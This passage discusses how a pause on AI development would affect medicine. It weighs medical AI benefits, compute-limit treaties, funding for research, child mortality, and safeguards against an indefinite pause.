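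The most obvious demand is that medical AI continue. In *What Really Needs a Pause*, akmaier warns that restrictions on AI carry a "danger of lost access" to tools such as medical imaging and protein structure prediction. These tools do not require superintelligence, and their benefits can be substantial. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening with AI support, compared with 73.8% without it.

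But medical AI isn't always easy to separate from dangerous AI. In the comments on *The costs of caution*, one reader argues that caution about large language models need not delay medicine, and another replies that an AI as good at viral genomes as GPT-4 is at language would threaten civilization. Limits on computing power can also restrict useful systems. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid training a new model with that much computation unless it were granted an exception. Regulators would have to examine medical systems one by one and keep some under close control.

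Barnett thinks medical AI alone would not be enough, because he expects AI agents that can do many kinds of work to improve health far more than specialised tools. He also argues that the abilities that make such agents useful make them dangerous. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* likewise compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may soon drive most other progress. If this is right, exempting medical AI would prevent some, but not nearly all, of the harm a pause does. However, people could keep using existing models during a pause on building more capable ones. One reader of that essay expects economic growth of comfortably more than 5% a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, as people found new uses for it.

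Governments could also spend much more on medical research. In one online debate, a participant proposed putting $200 billion a year into longevity instead of AI, and another answered that humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. Some of the money would certainly be wasted, but if the research succeeded, fewer people would die during a pause. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence.

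The poor could benefit much sooner. Nearly five million children die each year before they turn five, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Governments already have a duty to save them, and a pause would make neglecting that duty harder to excuse. A country that asks the world's poorest people to wait for better medicine should at least pay for the vaccines, bednets and antibiotics they could use now.

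The sick need protection against a pause that never ends. Bostrom worries that people who are neither very old nor very ill will always decide when to launch, and that waiting a few more decades will usually suit them. By the time they grow old, younger people with the same reasons for delay will have replaced them. Regular reviews would help, especially if seriously ill people and representatives of poor countries had votes. Anyone who wanted to extend the pause would then have to justify it to people who might die before the next review.
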